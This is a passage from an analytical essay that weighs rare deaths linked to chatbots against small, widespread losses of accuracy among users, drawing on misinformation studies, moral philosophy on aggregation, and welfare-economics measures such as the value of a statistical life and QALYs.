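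The flagged content did more damage per view. One false item in the experiments lowered the intention to vaccinate by 1.5 percentage points, according to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*. But hardly anyone saw such items. Vaccine links received 2.7 billion views altogether, and flagged ones accounted for 0.3% of these, or 8.1 million. Allen (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, puts the number of American users at about 233 million, so there was one flagged view for every 29 users. If each view had the full 1.5-point effect, the average loss would be:

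8.1 million × 1.5 ÷ 233 million = 0.05 percentage points per user

That agrees with the published estimate for flagged content. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* gives an estimate of 2.28 points per user for unflagged content, 46 times as much. Milder headlines could add up to that with about three views per user, or 700 million views in all, if each had half the effect of the false item (0.75 points). The story about the doctor alone had 54.9 million views, nearly seven times as many as all the flagged content combined.

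A fall of 2.28 percentage points across 233 million people is equivalent to about 5.3 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated. Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without the sceptical content. Their figure is lower because not everyone who intends to get vaccinated does so, and Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes it as a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It is the only number in this evidence that comes close to measuring the fourth quantity, resulting harm, since unvaccinated people were more likely to die of COVID-19.

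The calculation uses effects measured in a survey, where participants were told to read the headlines, and a headline may have less effect in a crowded feed. The simplest version of the formula also assumes that a user's tenth sceptical headline has as much effect as the first. These problems affect the absolute numbers more than the comparison, because flagged and unflagged headlines went through the same procedure and the 46-fold gap between them is wide enough to allow for large errors.

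The Facebook figures can't be applied to chatbots, but the method could be, and so could the warning about where to look. A company that searched only for its chatbot's most outrageous falsehoods would be doing what Facebook's fact-checkers did. Careless speech, like the headline about the doctor, may contain no false statement, and a great many people may read it.

### The dispute over misinformation

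Some researchers think fears about misinformation, with or without AI, are exaggerated. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made this case about AI in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They accepted that AI would make misinformation easier to produce, but argued that supply had never limited how much of it people read, since the internet already held far more than they wanted. They expected improvements in quality to have little effect, because crude falsehoods already satisfied the people who wanted them. They also expected little effect from personalised messages, since the measured effects of such messages were small.

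Ceren Budak and colleagues reviewed research on social media in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated among a narrow fringe motivated to seek it out.

Duncan Watts worked on both Budak's paper and the Facebook study, and the two findings are compatible. If flagged falsehoods make up 0.3% of views, most people see little outright misinformation. The Facebook study challenges only the further conclusion that misleading content as a whole does little harm.

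Data from 2025 and 2026 strengthen the case that personalisation adds little to AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models information about each participant, including prior opinions and in some conditions demographic details, which increased the persuasive effect by only 0.43 points. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

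Studies disagree about whether conversation with an AI is more persuasive than a static message. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages. But in Hackenburg's much larger experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the advantage for GPT-4.5 was 52%. Earlier studies of leaflets, advertisements and posts may therefore underestimate how persuasive a chatbot can be when people do talk to it.

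The argument about demand is the most likely to fail for AI. It depends on people seeking out falsehoods, as the fringe on social media largely does. But a person who asks a chatbot when the polls close wants the truth and may get an error instead, and the 60% of Americans who read AI search summaries are too many to be a fringe. However, the errors in such answers are mostly mundane, and the NPR test suggests that chatbots may be better than search engines at handling the deliberate falsehoods that worry people most.

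The sceptics seem largely right about fabricated stories and targeted propaganda. But neither side has shown much about the ordinary errors in ordinary answers that make up Case B.

### How acute harms are counted

Estimates of acute harm from chatbots might look more solid. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

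These figures are also tiny rates multiplied by a very large user base, so they are sensitive to small errors. If the software that detects such conversations wrongly flagged one in a thousand unaffected users, it would produce nearly 800,000 false alarms a week, equal to two-thirds of the total for suicidal planning. OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably.

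The figures also count people in danger, most of whom might have been in the same danger without ChatGPT. Some may have been safer for having talked to it. OpenAI's estimates are closest to a measure of exposure, because they show how many vulnerable people are talking to the chatbot. Estimating how many it harms would require a baseline that is missing here, as it is in Case B.

Public records of actual injuries give numbers of a very different size. Li and colleagues counted 5 deaths, 68 cases in which AI spread misconceptions or false beliefs, and 6 in which it eroded trust in public information. When a report did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, they assumed the worst plausible outcome. Like the MIT tracker's ratings, their counts miss harms that accumulate.

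The number of deaths to which chatbots have contributed must be somewhere between a handful of reported cases and some fraction of the 1.2 million. That range is enormous, but acute harm is easier to assess in individual conversations. A clinician can read a conversation with a suicidal user and judge whether the reply was good. OpenAI had clinicians do this, and reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses in such sensitive conversations. We can recognize that as an improvement without knowing the total number of deaths. By contrast, a reviewer who reads a single conversation from Case B may find nothing wrong with it.

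### What nobody has measured

No study has yet traced chatbots' errors all the way to damage in a population, or done for chatbots what Allen, Watts and Rand did for Facebook. An example with invented numbers shows how much the size of the harm depends on the missing steps. Suppose each of the 200 million users in Case B asks 20 questions a year about public affairs. If 5.1% of the answers contain a clear error, as in Gardner's election test, users get about 200 million wrong answers a year, or one each. If they believe and remember one in ten of these, they form 20 million false beliefs.

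Whether that is a loss depends on what they would have believed without the chatbot. If search engines would have left them with 15 million false beliefs, the chatbot has added 5 million, or one for every 40 users. If search engines would have left them with 25 million, a chatbot with the same error rate has made the public better informed. The 5.1% is the only measured figure in this calculation.

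A randomised trial could supply some of the missing evidence. The University of Maryland designed one around the 2026 election, in which participants would use a chatbot called VIOLETS, use a search tool or answer unrelated questions. This is the right kind of comparison, but VIOLETS is a purpose-built tool that its developers check for accuracy before release, so the results would be weak evidence about general chatbots.

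A trial for Case B would have to be far bigger and longer. Suppose that a year of chatbot use lowers people's scores on a test of public knowledge by half a point out of 100, and that scores typically vary by 20 points from person to person. By the usual rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × (20 ÷ 0.5)² = 25,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more people than that, but for a conversation of a few minutes. In this trial, half of the participants would have to avoid chatbots, and presumably AI search summaries, for a year, whereas the persuasion experiments followed people for only a month.

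Even a perfect trial of this kind could miss damage to sources of information that both groups use. If AI-written errors spread into news sites and reference works, the control group will read them too, and the two groups will end up equally misinformed. A trial could miss a general loss of trust for the same reason. Only 37% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey trusted the news, the lowest share since 2015, according to Advanced Television, while the use of chatbots for news was rising. But only a tenth of respondents got news from chatbots, so something else probably explains most of the decline, and some of the lost trust may have been undeserved. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare whole towns or countries that adopted chatbots at different times. The same comparison could show whether people's opinions become more alike when millions consult the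 same few models.

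## Can many small harms outweigh a few grave ones?

Even if a trial measured exactly how much accuracy each user in Case B lost, an assessor would still have to decide whether 200 million small losses can add up to something worse than ten deaths. Philosophers call combining different people's gains and losses "aggregation", and they disagree about when it is legitimate. Under full aggregation, any harm can outweigh any other if enough people suffer it. Some philosophers reject aggregation and compare harms one person at a time. Others accept limited aggregation, which allows smaller harms to be added together only if each is serious enough to be compared with the gravest harm at stake.

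### From a headache to a death

*Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) defends full aggregation by accepting a conclusion that many people find shocking. Norcross argues that if enough people have mild headaches that will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person, the killing is permissible, and that some finite number of headaches is enough. He addresses consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, but the main part of his argument concerns only which results are worse, so it bears directly on severity.

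The argument proceeds in small steps. A sprained ankle is worse than a mild headache, but hardly anyone would say that one sprain is worse than billions of headaches, so some number of headaches must be worse than one sprain. Likewise, enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through graver injuries until some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death. "Worse than" is normally transitive: if X is worse than Y, and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z. Therefore, some number of headaches is worse than one death.

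The argument doesn't establish how many headaches would outweigh a death, and the number could be enormous. If there were four steps from headaches to death, and 100 of the lesser harm outweighed one of the greater at each step, it would take 100 million headaches. If each step took 1,000, it would take a trillion, more than the number of people who have ever lived. Someone could therefore accept full aggregation and still think Case B, with 20 million users for every death in Case A, is less severe.

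To avoid Norcross's conclusion, one must reject a step or give up transitivity. The most natural step to reject is the last, because death seems worse than any amount of anything else. But then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Giving up transitivity creates a different problem. Norcross describes a driver who must send a trolley down one of three tracks, causing one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches worse than the broken legs, and the death worse than the headaches, then every option is worse than another the driver could have chosen.

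Norcross also points out that most people already accept trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many American lives each year, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one, even though most drivers gain convenience from a higher limit. He considers eight possible differences between this case and the headaches, and finds that none of them justifies treating the two differently. One is that drivers choose to take the risk, but children and pedestrians who are killed did not choose it. Another is that legislators let people die without killing them, but a man who left a baby to drown so that he could catch a train with a cure for headaches would seem to act as wrongly as a killer. The comparison is awkward for anyone who thinks that convenience can never justify a death. It is less exact than Norcross suggests, though, because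 faster roads save a regular driver many hours over the years, which is a larger benefit than avoiding the hour of mild pain in his example.

### Losses to separate people

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies even that five deaths are worse than one. In his example, six people need a drug. David needs the whole supply, while the other five need only a fifth each. If David owned the drug, he would do nothing wrong by keeping it, and Taurek sees no reason why another owner would have to give it to the five. If Taurek cared equally about all six, he would toss a coin, and he would do the same if fifty people needed the drug instead of five. "Suffering is not additive in this way," he writes, because many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's having a migraine.

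Taurek is right that nobody in Case B experiences 200 million losses. But an outcome might be worse without being worse for any one person. He also relies on the idea that a bystander may do whatever the person affected may do. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, considers the obvious reply that someone may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life because the arm is his, an excuse the bystander lacks. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, argue that Taurek's position was weaker than the one usually attributed to him. On the usual reading, his position is of little use to a safety team, because it would give the team no reason to fix a fault that will kill a thousand strangers before one that will kill ten others.

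The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a more persuasive example in his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on a man in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person can object only on their own behalf. A viewer who misses 15 minutes of football has a weak objection, and the viewers cannot combine their objections.

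Larry Temkin makes a similar judgement about outcomes. In a passage quoted in Tomlin's *On limited aggregation* (2017), he says nearly everyone agrees that it would be worse for fifty people to have AIDS or quadriplegia than for virtually any number to have a minor nosebleed. The harms in these examples differ greatly in severity, so the examples are compatible with adding up harms that are closer in severity, which both Scanlon and Temkin allow.

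### Relevant and irrelevant claims

According to limited aggregation, enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. Frances Kamm expresses the second claim as a Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, which holds that some gains and losses are too small to count when others have much more at stake. If a rescuer can either save one person's life or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat, the sore throat should not decide who lives.

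Voorhoeve (2014) turns this into a rule in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength. Formulas that only give extra weight to the worse off lack this relevance test, so under them enough headaches would still outweigh the death.

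The rule needs a test of relevance, and Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, bases one on how far people may favour themselves. A smaller harm is relevant to a larger one if a person may save herself from the smaller harm instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. She may let a stranger die to save herself from paraplegia, but not to avoid a headache. In Case B, a user plainly may not let a stranger die to keep a slightly more accurate picture of public spending, so on this test her claim is irrelevant to a death, and so are those of the other users.

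Many people seem to share these judgements. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophers' mailing list. In it, 63.9% said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. Another 31.2% said that neither could, and only 4.1% said that both could, as adding up all harms would imply. Voorhoeve warns that the sample was not representative. He also cites the public outrage in Oregon after officials setting priorities for Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, recommended in 1990 that tooth capping be ranked ahead of treatment for terminal appendicitis because it was more cost-effective.

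### Cycles, options and cut-offs

The rule can produce cycles. Voorhoeve supposes that a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death and that a billion severed fingers outweigh the thousand cases of paraplegia, but that a severed finger is irrelevant when weighed against a death. Compared in pairs, the fingers then take priority over the paraplegia, the paraplegia over the death, and the death over the fingers.

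Tomlin, who criticises limited aggregation on other grounds, does not find this troubling in a rule about whom to help. He points out that even a utilitarian's choices can form a cycle if one candidate for a benefit would be especially miserable about losing to a particular rival. But severity concerns how bad outcomes are, and a cycle in severity means that "worse than" is not transitive. Liao and Lim call current versions of limited aggregation "comparative" because they assess claims relative to one another, whereas an assessor using a severity scale gives each harm a fixed level, regardless of the alternatives. Voorhoeve's rule can therefore help a manager decide what to fix next, but an assessor cannot use it to assign severity levels.

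His rule also makes the right choice depend on options that nobody will take. If the choice is between preventing the paraplegia and saving the fingers, one should save the fingers. If saving the dying person becomes a third option, the fingers become irrelevant and one should prevent the paraplegia. The dying person's claim changes the decision, but that person still dies. Likewise, if a company removed the deadliest risk from its list, the order of the remaining risks might change.

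Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality contains the same pattern. Suppose you have a spare room and decide, permissibly, not to take in an asylum seeker because you value your privacy. Then an old friend, to whom you once promised a long stay, asks to come. You may not break the promise for the sake of privacy, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker. Your friend's request has changed what you should do, although you turn it down. The example shows that it need not be irrational to let a claim you reject affect your choice, but a promise creates a special duty to one person, and it is less obvious that a stranger's claim should have the same effect when it has no chance of prevailing. *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (2018) argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with his rule's cycles fails.

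Critics also ask why the line between relevant and irrelevant harms falls where it does. The test of permissible self-concern gives a reason to draw a line but doesn't locate it precisely. Taurek thought a person may save their own arm rather than a stranger's life, but acknowledged that others disagreed. This imprecision matters for moderate harms such as a lost finger, but it matters little for Case B as described, because a change that nobody notices is far below any plausible line.

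Limited aggregation is harder to apply to mixed groups, whose members face harms of different severity. Tomlin supposes that we should save ten people from severe impairment rather than one person from death. He then adds ten people facing mild impairment to each side. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. If a claim counts only when it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the opposite side, the mild impairments count on the dying person's side but not on the other, so equal additions can reverse the verdict. Comparing every claim with the strongest one overall avoids this, but Tomlin argues that it has other counterintuitive results. Mann defends limited aggregation against Tomlin in *The relevance view*. Most AI safety work would help mixed groups, since better answers about medicine would prevent a few deaths and many small misunderstandings.

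Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses risk to argue that no view of this kind can be adequate. It seems right to spare someone a headache rather than remove a one-in-a-billion risk of a stranger's death. But someone who makes that choice a billion times, with different people each time, spares a billion headaches and allows one expected death, a trade that limited aggregation was supposed to forbid. A company faces similar choices whenever it makes a chatbot slightly more useful at some minute risk. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflict arises without any risk, and that it comes from mistaken principles about how separate choices over time fit together.

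### Effects too small to notice

The losses in Case B may count when harms are added up, even though the users do not notice them. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an effect can matter morally even if nobody can perceive it, and that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button once, which increases the current through every victim by an amount too small to feel. By the end all the victims are in severe pain, although no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

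One reply is that some effects are zero, not just too small to notice. Norcross discusses an example by Warren Quinn, in which a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and earns $10,000 each time he turns it up by one. He cannot feel any single increase, but at the top he is in such pain that he would return all the money to get back to 0. Quinn stipulates that no single step makes any difference to the man's comfort. Norcross answers that this cannot be true of every step. The man is silent at 0 and screaming at 1,000, so at least one step must change his condition, even if only from definitely not screaming to a borderline case. Some steps therefore harm him, though he may not be able to tell which.

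These arguments concern many small effects on the same person, whereas in Case B many people each lose a little. They show that a single careless answer can matter because of what a year of such answers does to one user. They also show how a diffuse harm could become grave, if people relied on several flawed chatbots for decades and ended up seriously misinformed. Each would then have a strong claim of her own. But the arguments give no reason to think that slight losses to 200 million people add up to a grave one.

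The possibility of zero effect is a bigger problem for Case B. A user who overestimates the cost of pensions but never votes, argues or spends money on that basis may have lost nothing, unless accurate beliefs are good in themselves. If every user were like that, the total harm would be zero even under full aggregation, but that is unlikely. If errors shifted 20,000 votes across many districts, nearly all of those votes would change no result, but a few might decide a close race. The average loss can therefore be above zero even if almost every user loses nothing.

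### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

How bad Case A seems depends on whether it is judged by people's prospects before the deaths ("ex ante") or by the outcomes ("ex post"). Each of the 200 million users faced, on average, a 1 in 20 million risk of dying, so ex ante both cases impose something tiny on everyone, whereas ex post ten people in Case A have died.

Johann Frick defends the use of prospects within contractualism, and his paper's subtitle describes the aim as counting the numbers without aggregating (Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*). Because the same people use the chatbot in both cases, each user can compare a 1 in 20 million risk of her own death with a slight loss of accuracy in her own beliefs. At $10 million per death, avoiding the risk is worth 50 cents to her. If she would pay more than that to avoid the loss of accuracy, Case B is worse for her, and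 if all users are alike, it is worse for all of them. Full aggregation gives the same break-even value, but this comparison doesn't add one person's loss to another's.

Scanlon originally judged principles by what Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, calls "the foreseeable distribution of outcomes across individuals". If someone will foreseeably die under a principle, her objection has its full strength even though nobody yet knows who she is. But this approach would condemn much of ordinary life. If a death always outweighs convenience, higher speed limits are wrong, and so is offering a useful chatbot that contributes to ten deaths a year, unless it also saves lives.

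Comparing people's prospects creates the opposite problem, because the strength of a claim then depends on whether anyone can tell who will die. Suppose a company can either save one named user who will otherwise certainly die or remove a fault that will kill 1,000 of its 200 million users. Each user's risk from the fault is 1 in 200,000, so the named user takes priority if we compare individual prospects without adding them. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, calls it implausible to prioritize identified victims in this way. In his example, we can either save a hundred Texans from certain death or remove a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed, which would save 800 people in expectation. Francis argues that we should protect the New Yorkers, because a small risk of death is still relevant when weighed against a certain death.

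Norcross uses two examples to argue that unidentified victims matter as much as identified ones. A governor who used a bomb to kill the unidentified survivors of a disaster would do no less wrong than one who first had them listed by name. In the second example, a dictator has condemned two prisoners and sets a randomising machine to spare one, but a deputy unplugs it before it chooses, so both die. There is no fact about which prisoner the machine would have saved, but the deputy's act is still as bad as killing one person. An unseen victim's death is just as bad as a visible victim's, even though people give more readily to victims they can see.

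The choice of perspective also affects the cases for compensation and disaster prevention. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that prospects cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices are owed compensation, which the families in Case A would surely expect. Judging small risks by prospects also weakens the case for preventing rare disasters, the main concern of the companies' safety frameworks. According to a *Summary* of her work, Emma Curran argues that efforts to reduce catastrophic risk give future individuals only weak complaints from either perspective. Steuwer, however, argues that limited aggregation faces a dilemma when based on outcomes, which strengthens the case for prospects.

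Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, rejects treating risk the same way in every case, and would judge it by people's prospects where their claims do not conflict at the moment of decision. This distinction fits chatbots fairly well. Before release, all users may share an interest in accepting a minute risk for a useful product. Once a particular user is in danger, her interests can conflict with everyone else's.

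### A certain small loss or a small chance of death

So far Case B has meant a small, certain loss to each user. But the case is defined only as one where nobody can identify an injury, so it could include injuries that nobody can trace. A false belief about a vaccine or a food recall may do most people no harm and kill a few. The users then face a small chance of a grave loss, just as they do in Case A.

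The two kinds of harm are easy to confuse because they can have the same expected value. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses this similarity to argue for full aggregation. He says it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death. He also says it is better for the five million to run that risk than for some much larger number of people to have day-long headaches. He concludes that one death is better than that many headaches. Someone who judges by outcomes can reject the second comparison, because the risk means about five deaths among the five million people. The comparison sounds reasonable because people take such risks themselves, for instance when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers.

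Many epistemic harms involve chances of this kind. Sceptical Facebook content put some Americans off vaccination, and some of them probably died as a result, though no investigator could say which. In one of the previous section's invented calculations, a chatbot added 5 million false beliefs in a year. If one in 500,000 of those contributed to a death, there would be ten deaths. Nobody has measured the real effect, and chatbots could reduce deaths overall if they correct more dangerous beliefs than they create.

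If such deaths occur, limited aggregation is no longer a reason to dismiss Case B. Voorhoeve makes the same point about the common cold, which occasionally develops into a life-threatening lung infection. In a large enough population, leaving colds untreated will foreseeably make some people gravely ill, and their claims are relevant even though a cold is normally trivial.

In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) discusses the resulting conflict in public health, where saving more people can mean passing over those most at risk. An AI company faces the same conflict if it must choose between correcting health answers for everyone and protecting the few users in immediate danger.

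The table shows which case a person should prevent under each approach if they could prevent only one. The right-hand column assumes that ten more people die in Case B than would have died without the chatbot.

| Approach | Case B is only small losses | Case B also includes ten untraceable deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Case B if the average loss is worth more than 50 cents | Case B |
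| One person at a time, by outcomes | Case A | A tie |
| Limited aggregation, by outcomes | Case A | A tie |
| Prospects, with equal risk for every user | Case B if each user would rather run the risk than bear the loss | Case B |

Both ties come from comparing ten deaths with ten deaths. On limited aggregation, the small losses are like Kamm's sore throat, too slight to break the tie. An eleventh death in Case B would give it priority on that view, and enough cases of financial ruin or serious illness might do the same, but doubling the number of slightly misinformed users would change nothing. If we compare one person at a time, the cases would still tie even with a thousand deaths in Case B. On full aggregation, the ranking depends on the average loss, which a large trial could help to estimate.

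If we judge by prospects, the answer depends mostly on how much anyone knew about who was in danger. The figure of 1 in 20 million assumes that every user ran the same risk. But suppose the ten deaths in Case A were all among users who showed signs of suicidal planning, and that these users made up 0.15% of the total, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. The group would contain 300,000 people, and each would have run a risk of 1 in 30,000, worth about $330 at $10 million per death. A slight loss of accuracy is a much weaker complaint, so a company that could recognise the group in advance would have to put Case A first.

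## Can welfare economics put both harms on one scale?

Adding up losses to different people requires a unit that can measure both a death and a slightly less accurate belief. Welfare economics, which studies how policies affect people's well-being, offers several. Governments already use money to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Health economists count years of healthy life, and some theorists add up whole lifetimes of well-being, with extra weight for the worst off. Each unit gives a break-even value for Case B, but finding out whether the users lose more than that is much harder.

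### Money

Economists who put a price on safety ask about small risks, because nobody can give a sensible price for avoiding certain death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one of them would survive who would otherwise have died. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life:

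Value of a statistical life = payment ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

At this value the ten deaths in Case A cost $100 million, which gives the familiar break-even value of 50 cents per user.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a higher figure, $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that figure, Case A costs $142 million and the break-even value is 71 cents. The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, which would give a break-even value of 46 cents. The department has used the same method since 2013, so the increase reflects adjustments for prices and real incomes rather than greater official concern about deaths. Those same changes would probably also raise what users would pay for accuracy.

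British values are much lower. In *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost, and the rest is mostly lost production and other financial costs. Ten such deaths come to £22.6 million, or 11 pence per user. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about 15 cents, a fifth of the American break-even value.

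Part of the gap probably arises because American officials rely mainly on studies of the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, while British officials rely on surveys. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, found that the survey method for road deaths had not changed since 1997.

Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, warn that the value of a statistical life depends on income, so analysts must also examine who gains and who loses. Suppose all ten deaths in Case A happened in a country where people would pay only a tenth as much to reduce the same risk. The deaths would then be valued at $10 million in total, although they would be no less bad for the people who died. A loss worth 5 cents to each of the chatbot's 200 million users worldwide,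 most of them richer, would equal that amount.

Analysts can correct for this by using one value for everybody, or by giving more weight to a poor person's dollar. The UK government's guidance on assessing public spending, *The Green Book (2026)*, includes a formula for such weights. A group's weight is the ratio of median income to the group's income, raised to the power of 1.3. A pound gained or lost by people on half the median income therefore counts about 2.5 times as much as a pound gained or lost by people on the median. Officials who use these weights must also show the unweighted result.

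The UK government also warns that its values are averages from the whole population and are not meant for emergencies or rescues. The $100 million for Case A therefore values a risk spread over all the users before anyone knows who will die. A company that can see a particular user in danger could not use that figure to justify failing to help her.

### Healthy time

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life in perfect health. A year at 50% quality counts as 0.5 QALYs, so extending two people's lives by one such year each is worth one QALY, as the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025) explains. The committee checks the British government's assessments of new regulations.

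If each victim in Case A would have lived another 40 years in good health, the ten deaths take away 400 years of healthy life. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the total loss is about 210 million minutes, and the break-even value is 1.05 minutes per user.

The same number describes the risk that each user ran in Case A. A 1 in 20 million chance of losing 40 years reduces a person's life expectancy by 1.05 minutes. Nielsen, Chilton and McDonald (2026), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements*, propose life expectancy as a common basis for the value of a statistical life, the value of a life year and the value of a QALY, so that government departments can make consistent decisions. At present a user's minute has several prices:

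| Value used | Cost of Case A | Break-even value per user |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million per death | $100 million | 50 cents |
| US transport value, $14.2 million per death | $142 million | 71 cents |
| British workplace value, £2.264 million per death | £22.6 million | 11 pence |
| *Green Book* value, £70,000 per QALY | £28 million | 14 pence |
| NICE values, £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY | £8 million to £12 million | 4 to 6 pence |

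The Regulatory Policy Committee gives both QALY values, the first in 2020/21 prices. NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England should offer, was using the lower range for its general assessments in 2025. The calculation counts later years as much as earlier ones. Discounting later years would reduce the figures in the last two rows. Even without discounting, switching from one official British value to the other changes the break-even value by a factor of more than three.

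A minute per user is far too little for a QALY study to detect. Spread over a year, it equals a fall in quality of life from 1 to 0.999998, and health economists usually give these scores to two or three decimal places. The harm in Case B would round to zero for each user, so the total across all 200 million users would also be zero.

QALYs also measure health, and a mistaken belief about public spending doesn't make anyone ill. The harm therefore counts only through its consequences, but those would not have to be large. If errors sent people to the wrong office or made them fill in a form twice, the average user might waste three minutes a year. Wasting a minute is not as bad as losing a minute of life, because the person still lives through it. If it is half as bad, the loss is equivalent to 1.5 minutes of life per user, and Case B is worse than Case A.

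A broader British measure, the wellbeing year or WELLBY, is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction for one year, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the victims in Case A would have rated their lives at 7 for 40 years, and death counts as 0, the loss from the ten deaths is 2,800 WELLBYs. The break-even value is then 0.000014 of a point per user, which no survey could detect either. Another drawback is that a comforting error counts as a benefit on this measure. A man who wrongly believes that his pension is secure may be more satisfied than one who knows the truth, at least until he retires.

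### Extra weight for the worst off

So far every lost minute has counted equally, but many people think a loss is worse when it falls on somebody who ends up with less. A social welfare function can include this judgement. It turns each person's well-being into a number and adds the numbers, and the total ranks the outcomes. The legal scholar Matthew Adler develops the theory in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012), where he argues for giving priority to people whose lives as a whole go worse. A standard version is:

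W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

g(w) = w^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), or ln w when γ = 1

Here w is a person's lifetime well-being, which can be measured in good years, and γ (gamma) sets the strength of the priority. If γ is 0, the function adds up the years. If γ is 1, a little extra time for someone with 40 good years counts twice as much as the same time for someone with 80. If γ is 2, it counts four times as much.

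This γ is different from the 1.3 in the *Green Book* formula, which reflects an estimate that an extra pound adds less to a rich person's well-being than to a poorer person's. Adler's priority applies to well-being itself, after any such adjustment for money.

Suppose that everyone would have had 80 good years and that the ten victims in Case A get only 40. In Case B each user loses a tiny amount of time, d, from a life of 80 years, which lowers W by about d ÷ 80^γ. The two cases are equally bad when:

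10 × [g(80) − g(40)] = 200,000,000 × d ÷ 80^γ

When γ is 2, g(80) − g(40) is 1/40 − 1/80, or 1/80. Multiplying by 10 and by 80² gives 800, and dividing by 200 million gives 0.000004 years, or 2.1 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for other values of γ. Its middle column shows how many years, lost in small amounts from lives of about 80 years, are equivalent to one death.

| γ | One death counts as | Break-even value per user |
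|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 years | 1.05 minutes |
| 1 | 55 years | 1.5 minutes |
| 2 | 80 years | 2.1 minutes |
| 5 | 300 years | 7.9 minutes |
| 10 | About 4,500 years | 2 hours |

Moderate priority barely affects the comparison. Going from no priority to a γ of 2 doubles the break-even value, which is a small change when Case B has 20 million users for every death. Two people could disagree about how much priority the worst off deserve and still rank the cases the same way, unless they valued each user's loss at between one and two minutes, and nobody knows the loss nearly that precisely.

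The difference is larger when the victims are younger. If the ten had died at 20, the break-even value would be 1.6 minutes with no priority and 6.3 minutes with a γ of 2, which is still a small change compared with the uncertainty about Case B.

These figures all come from applying the function to outcomes. If an assessor applies it to prospects instead, priority has no effect. In Case A every user starts with the same expectation of 80 years and loses 1.05 minutes of it, so no one is worse off than anyone else, and the break-even value stays at 1.05 minutes whatever the value of γ.

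A very high γ gives the deaths priority in almost any realistic comparison, but at any finite γ, harm to enough users would outweigh them. Giving the deaths priority regardless of the number of users would require limited aggregation or a strict rule that the worst off come first.

### What would a user pay for accuracy?

A break-even value of 71 cents or two minutes is useful only if somebody can estimate the real loss. The UK government tells its officials to start from market prices, then look at people's behaviour, and ask people directly only if they lack good evidence of that behaviour. Each of these methods has problems when used to value accurate beliefs.

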